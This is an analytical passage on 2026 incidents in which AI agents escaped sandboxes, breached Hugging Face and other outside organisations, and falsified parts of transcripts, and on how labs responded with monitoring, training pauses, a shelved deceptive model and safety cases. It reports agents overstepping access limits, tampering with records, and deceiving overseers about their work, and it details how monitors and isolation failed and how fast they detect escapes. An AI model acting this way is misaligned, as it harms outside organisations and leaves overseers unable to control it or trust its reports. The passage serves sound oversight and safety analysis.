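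In October OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but a replay is easier to catch than a new attack, because OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour and a recorded agent can't react to being watched.

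Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, to make one action look like another. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These findings are hard to reconcile without more detail. The tampering may matter less in this case because the agents described their deception openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

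The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR excluded the earlier incidents during training, along with OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The pollution auditors in Gujarat also needed the goodwill of the companies they examined, though their conflict of interest was much stronger.

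A commenter on the forum version of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board. METR itself has called for a more regular process, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, in which AI companies would keep systematic logs of incidents and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

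### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

Tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic affected outsiders. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports three victims and attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April.

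Anthropic relied on the test set-up to keep its models away from real targets, but the set-up was wrong. The company disclosed the breaches on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest of these evaluations. A model that attacks a target it has been told is part of an exercise may be doing what the tester asked. Such a breach can therefore be less worrying as evidence about the model than the attack on Hugging Face, but the difference is small for the organisation whose systems the model enters.

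The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Calculating a failure rate from this count would require knowing how many tests the companies ran and how many incidents went unnoticed.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI slowed its model development in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that.

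OpenAI used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and extend its monitoring to more of its research. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored models. This is much less than Barak thinks may be necessary, since he says monitoring may need more computation than the work itself. OpenAI may also need more monitoring as its models improve.

On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration mistake to get past the new isolation and reach the internet, where it queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome. OpenAI has also built a central control that can cut off a research model's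 output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The table compares how long people or monitors took to notice each failure.

| Failure | Safeguard that failed | What detected it | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message board, 12 May | Separation between agents | An internal OpenAI team | About two weeks |
| Takeover of the package service, 26 June | Security of the shared service | A network monitor | One day, but the run continued |
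| New route to the internet, 8 July | Isolation from the internet | A security monitor, after agents attacked OpenAI's own systems | 11 days |
| Entry into Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | Hugging Face's outer defences | Hugging Face | Two days at most |
| Escape during training, 20 September | Network configuration | OpenAI's expanded monitoring | 15 minutes |

An escape to the internet was detected about 1,000 times faster in September than in July. This comparison slightly overstates the new system's improvement, because OpenAI wasn't running its best monitors on the test in July. But the September case is stronger evidence than the replay, because it was unplanned and the monitor had to catch it live.

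Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model wasn't one of those whose training it had just paused.

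This is the clearest case of a safeguard working before any harm reached the public. It required only tests that could show one model to be worse than another and managers willing to act on the results, not proof. The case does not show how many faults those tests miss. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, although the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

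OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. This is the retraining step in Bowman's plan, and it carries the same risk of hiding the deception instead of removing it.

The pauses and the shelved release were OpenAI's own decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. A company that is willing to do this now may be less willing when a competitor is ahead.

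### What the incidents do for each side

Supporters of provable safety can point out that many of the technical failures were failures of isolation and configuration. These are properties of ordinary software, and engineers can state them much more precisely than honesty or good intentions. Verified containment software already exists on a small scale, and its guarantees don't depend on how a model was trained.

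A proof of the wrong property would not have helped, though. OpenAI writes that the agents had no direct internet access during the attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet through a service that had its own connection. If engineers had proved that no sandbox ever connects directly to the internet, the proof would have been valid, and the attack would not have broken that rule.

A better specification would forbid any agent action that sends data to the internet by any route or changes anything another agent can see. METR notes that the package service wasn't designed to keep different users' activity apart. Anyone who tried to prove that the system met this stronger specification would therefore have failed, and would have found the problem before the agents did. This is probably the best argument for formal verification in the episode, because the attempt would have been useful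 even without producing a proof.

Once the engineers had found the problem, they might not have needed a proof, because they could have removed the shared service. OpenAI removed it after the attack. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that it now also considers it responsible to train its most capable models without live internet access.

Formal verification would not have changed the human decisions either. People chose to let the run continue on 27 June, to resume testing on 7 July and to leave the monitors off. OpenAI also warns that gaps often appear through several small, apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. A proof would therefore have to be repeated after each change. OpenAI's own solution is to test the sandboxes continuously by having AI agents attack them.

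Supporters of robust-enough safety can reply that people contained the damage and corrected the faults without any proofs. Hugging Face stopped the attack, OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and somebody noticed the next known escape within minutes. OpenAI's main lesson from the attack also fits their position, since the company wants several overlapping, independent controls for every security objective in case any one of them fails.

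But in July all the layers on OpenAI's side failed, and Hugging Face, the company under attack, had to stop the attack itself. An organisation with weaker security might have taken much longer. The agents' aim also limited the harm. They had administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems, but they were looking for clues about a test score. Agents trying to destroy data or hide copies of themselves could have done more harm in the same two days.

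These incidents do not show what a more capable system would do. The agents left thousands of readable messages, made many mistakes and got in each other's way. Investigators can also study only the incidents that somebody noticed, so they would miss a system that is better at avoiding notice.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI proposed a more general rule on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The rule would require structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

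The guidelines cover several of the failures from July. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits on that rate that block further progress when reached. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use inside or outside the company.

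ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports OpenAI's proposal that several senior managers should review the safety case for each training run and that any of them should be able to veto the run. Managers responsible for training would have safety included in their performance reviews, giving them a personal stake in it. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically, although a mistaken decision like that of 27 June could still let it continue.

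These measures are good practices, but none of them provides a mathematical proof of safety or an upper bound on the probability of harm. Listing them does not yet make a safety case, by which Feakins and colleagues mean an argument that a system is acceptably safe. A safety case would have to connect the practices to a level of risk that somebody has agreed to accept.

OpenAI's own figures show what part of one might look like. If a model escapes from its sandbox, the monitor alerts the staff within 30 minutes. They then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they stop the model within 35 seconds. The whole response takes about an hour. In July the agents took more than 30 hours to get from the escape to the breach, so the staff would have had about 29 hours to spare.

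A reviewer can question the argument's assumptions when they are written out like this. Someone would have to show how often the monitor misses an escape. The staff would have to order the stop, which their colleagues did not do on 27 June. Most importantly, the next model would have to be nearly as slow as the last one. If it could do serious harm within an hour of escaping, the safeguards would be too late even if they worked as planned, and PocketOS's agent did its damage in nine seconds.

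By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, though both are part of the organisation whose models they review.

OpenAI has since proposed common rules for the industry, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking AI past each agreed limit, beginning with a check of how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would lie or what evidence would be enough to pass it.
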